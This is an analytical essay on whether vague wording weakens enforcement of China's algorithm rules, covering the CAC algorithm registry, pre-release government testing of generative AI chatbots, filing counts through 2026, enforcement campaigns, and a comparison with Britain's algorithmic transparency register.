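Larsen wrote in 2022 that the recommendation provisions are hard to enforce because they are open to arbitrary interpretation. Evidence since then suggests that loose wording gives regulators room to act, at least on generative AI. Companies must file their algorithms with the CAC, and officials test public chatbots and can keep them offline until satisfied with the answers. There is much less evidence on whether platforms obey the recommendation rules Larsen was writing about.

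### Larsen on enforcement

In his Brookings article, Larsen writes that companies can find the rules on recommendation algorithms complicated to follow, and that regulators can struggle to enforce them, because the law "often may be interpreted arbitrarily". He gives no example of either problem. His footnote leads back to Huld's China Briefing article of 6 January 2022, published almost eight weeks before the provisions took effect, so Huld could only predict how enforcement would go. Larsen repeated the prediction more than eight months after the provisions took effect, without adding evidence from those months.

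In his dissertation, he mentions a three-year plan from September 2021 for supervising all algorithms used online. He says the plan aims to build a supervision system and gradually introduce security assessments based on audits. He attributes it to the CAC and "nine co-regulators", although his footnote lists nine bodies including the CAC.

Larsen does not describe the algorithm registry in either text, but it grew out of the 2021 plan he mentions. Pi, Li and Singh explain in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) that the plan introduced the idea that companies should file their algorithms, and promised severe punishment for violations that officials found through these filings. The recommendation provisions then made filing compulsory for some services. The CAC set up an online portal and began publishing filings in August 2022, months before Larsen's article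 appeared.

The World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024), which lists Larsen among its contributors, classes the interim measures as "rules-based", meaning they set detailed, specific requirements. It says such rules can allow consistent enforcement but may also be unreliable to enforce. It associates inconsistent interpretation with a different approach, in which governments set broad principles and leave the details to organizations. Larsen's 2022 complaint fits that approach better. The paper is a collective work and says it does not speak for the people it lists, so it is poor evidence of whether he changed his mind.

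### What companies file

Services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people must file. None of the three rules defines which services these are, but Pi and colleagues report that in practice the requirement covers all AI services open to the public in China, including those developed abroad.

A company files through the CAC's portal:

1. It submits its business license, the identity of its legal representative, and the name of an employee responsible for the algorithm, with proof of employment.
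2. It describes the algorithm, including its data sources, design and logic.
3. It assesses the algorithm's security on a CAC template. There are seven templates for different kinds of algorithm. For a video feed, the company must cover the range of content that users see. For a delivery service, it must explain how it evaluates the algorithm's decisions.
4. It describes the product, including the number of monthly users, the controls over personalization and the protections for minors.
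5. It writes a summary for the public in plain language.

The CAC then checks the paperwork and issues a filing number. It publishes only the names of the algorithm, company and product, the type of algorithm, its main purpose and the filing number. It releases these details in batches as Word documents, with no searchable database. Users can learn that a company has filed an app's recommendation algorithm, but not what risks the company found in it.

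Under Article 24 of the recommendation provisions, companies must file within ten working days after they start offering a service. They have ten working days to report any change and twenty to cancel the filing if they end the service. On paper, companies are notifying the regulator rather than asking for permission. Article 27 also requires a security assessment. The deep synthesis provisions and the interim measures also impose both duties.

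The fines are too small to matter much to a company like Tencent. Under the recommendation provisions, a company that fails to file gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, officials can suspend updates to its service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). Losing access to the market is a stronger threat. Pi and colleagues report that some app stores have removed apps that broke the rules and now ask for a filing number before they list a new one. Shenzhen also rewards filing, with subsidies of up to 1 million yuan per algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for not filing.

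### Testing a chatbot before release

Article 17 of the interim measures refers companies to the same filing procedure, but in practice the CAC added a second, much harder one for generative AI. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructed the new procedure from official documents, Chinese legal commentary and interviews with lawyers who had guided companies through it. The interviews took place between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another, but they agreed that the procedure kept changing.

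It has lasted, however. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) of the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners still describe a "dual filing" requirement for generative AI products.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI services that meet the public opinion test | Generative AI services open to the public |
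| Handled by | Central CAC, online | Provincial CAC office, online and in person |
| Documents | Company details, description of the algorithm and product, self-assessment | The same, plus terms of service, rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions |
| Review | Check of the paperwork | Repeated tests of the model |
| Timing | Up to ten working days after launch, according to the rules | Before public release |

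Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, went through both. Baidu made two algorithm filings for the underlying model, one as the provider of a consumer app and website and one as a technical supporter for business customers. By March 2025 ERNIE Bot was also among the services that had completed the generative AI filing, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The lawyers did not discuss Baidu's case in particular, but they described the following steps for a chatbot of this kind:

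1. The company makes the ordinary algorithm filing.
2. The authorities ask for the generative AI filing. Some lawyers said companies could also start this step themselves.
3. The company tests its own model and submits the results. Technical guidelines from February 2024 called for at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample, at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was not supposed to answer. A national standard from 2025 is now the usual benchmark.
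4. The company gives officials test accounts. They, or outside agencies working for them, question the chatbot, mainly to check content security.
5. If the answers do not satisfy them, the company trains the model further and the officials test it again. This can take several rounds.
6. Once the officials accept the filing, the company can release the chatbot. They stay in touch with the company afterwards, much as they do with social media platforms.

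An app that only calls an already filed model faces an easier process. For example, a travel company that builds a trip planner on ERNIE would register it with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Both kinds of product must show users the model's name and number, according to the CAC's notice on recently filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their security assessments with a local CAC office and did not need a license. Sheehan found that regulators did not accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, also finds that the process "resembles a licensing regime". If a company cannot release a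 chatbot until officials accept its filing, the filing works as a license. Zhang's description may still fit products that only needed the ordinary algorithm filing.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so it is hard to tell how many models the authorities have kept off the market. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The authorities had not necessarily blocked the rest, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to release them.

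### How many have filed?

The CAC keeps separate lists for the two procedures. The list of generative AI services has grown quickly, as figures from Bit Wise, Concordia AI, the CAC and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) show:

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps registered that use a filed model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – | Bit Wise |
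| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | Concordia AI; MLex |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The CAC accepted 238 services in 2024, 446 in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and might limit the full procedure to high-risk models. That August the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the process and lower companies' costs. The pace has risen since then, which could be because the agency has more staff, companies are better prepared or the tests are lighter. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

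The list of algorithm filings is longer, and Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organizations by November 2025. About three quarters of the organizations had filed only one algorithm, while Tencent had filed 33, ByteDance 23 and Baidu 19. DeepSeek had two entries, the first of which appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company became famous abroad.

About 87% of the entries concern generative AI, which leaves only about 740 for everything else, including recommendation, search, ranking and the scheduling of delivery riders. Most of the registry's growth is therefore of little use for understanding the algorithms that Larsen discusses. The counts also measure paperwork rather than conduct, since a delivery company can describe its algorithm accurately and still give its riders too little time to make deliveries.

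### Campaigns, removals and fines

The CAC mostly polices conduct through campaigns, in which it announces a list of problems and gives companies a few months to fix them. The campaign most relevant to the recommendation provisions ran from November 2024 to February 2025. The CAC and three other agencies told platforms to deal with feeds that trap users in a narrow range of content, manipulated lists of popular topics, pressure on delivery riders and unfair price differences. Companies first had to inspect themselves and correct any problems they found, and officials then checked the results.

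A campaign against the misuse of AI followed in April 2025, and one of its targets was generative AI offered to the public without a filing. In June, the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage. The agency's own figure covers several kinds of violation, so it does not show how many services had skipped the filing.

Later that year the CAC targeted AI impersonations of public figures in live-stream sales and content without the required labels, according to *China TMT*, an update on Chinese technology regulation from the law firm Bird & Bird. The CAC's Shanghai office ran its own campaign on generative AI.

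In September 2025, in a case directly relevant to Larsen's list of discouraged behavior, the CAC had its Shanghai office summon the social media company Xiaohongshu because its list of popular topics featured too much celebrity trivia. The office issued a warning and ordered the company to correct the problem and discipline the people responsible. The recommendation provisions do not mention celebrities, but vague terms such as "harmful" information in the broader rules on online content made it easier for regulators to intervene.

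None of these measures involved a large fine. The CAC can impose one when a law authorizes it. In July 2022, it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, more than $1 billion, under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. But it has relied more on summonses, orders and removals for violations of the algorithm rules.

### The British register

Pi and colleagues compare the Chinese registry with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. They studied official documents, filing templates and published entries. They did not try to measure whether either registry works, and they could not observe how Chinese officials verify what companies submit.

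The British register has been compulsory for central government departments since February 2024. It grew from fewer than ten records in 2022 to about eighty in 2025. Anyone can search it online and read how a tool works, what data it uses and what risks the department sees. But nobody outside the department checks the record, and departments face no penalty for leaving a tool out.

A tool that two English police forces developed to predict domestic abuse illustrates the weakness. In its 2022 record, the police listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool came into use. By 2025 they had not added the assessment or updated the record, so readers had to learn from other sources that the project was on hold.

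China's regulator gets detailed information and can act on it, but the public sees only an outline. The British public gets the details, although no regulator enforces the duty. The comparison is limited because the Chinese registry mainly covers companies, while the British one covers the government's own tools. Still, it shows that a register can serve purposes other than transparency. Even the brief Chinese entries show which companies are active and how quickly generative AI is spreading.

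Pi and colleagues also find that the Chinese registry is easy to extend. The CAC built it for recommendation algorithms, then used it for deep synthesis and generative AI. It published the first batch of deep synthesis algorithms on 23 June 2023, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations*. Pi and colleagues note that the December 2025 draft on human-like AI services also called for registration. The CAC's list for September and October 2026 included one such service. The Carnegie Endowment says the registry has become a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance, so its absence from Larsen's account is a significant gap.

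### Does vague wording weaken enforcement?

Larsen is right that vague rules make life difficult for companies. The lawyers told Bit Wise that experiences might differ between companies and that the procedure could change within three months. A start-up cannot easily plan a launch without knowing how many rounds of testing to expect.

Larsen's claim about regulators is weaker. According to industry insiders, the CAC used the rules' loose wording to extend the generative AI filing to some products meant only for businesses. It also added in-person consultations and tests that, as Pi and colleagues point out, have no explicit legal basis. If the rules had been more precise, the CAC might have had to amend them first. Because companies need the CAC to accept their filings, it can get them to change a model without formally penalizing them or even rejecting the filing.

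Regulators face practical difficulties, but these come more from a lack of capacity, including too few engineers, than from the wording of the rules. They have to review thousands of filings, and Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify the technical details.

Larsen's view holds up better for the recommendation provisions. Platforms can file these algorithms after launch, and officials check only the paperwork, so the CAC has less leverage over them than over a new chatbot. It can still summon a company, as it did with Xiaohongshu, but only if someone notices a problem. The limits on price discrimination and the protections for delivery riders took effect in March 2022, yet more than two and a half years later four agencies still thought they needed a campaign on both. This suggests platforms had not fully complied, although feeds and delivery schedules are also hard to inspect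 from outside, however clearly the rules are written.
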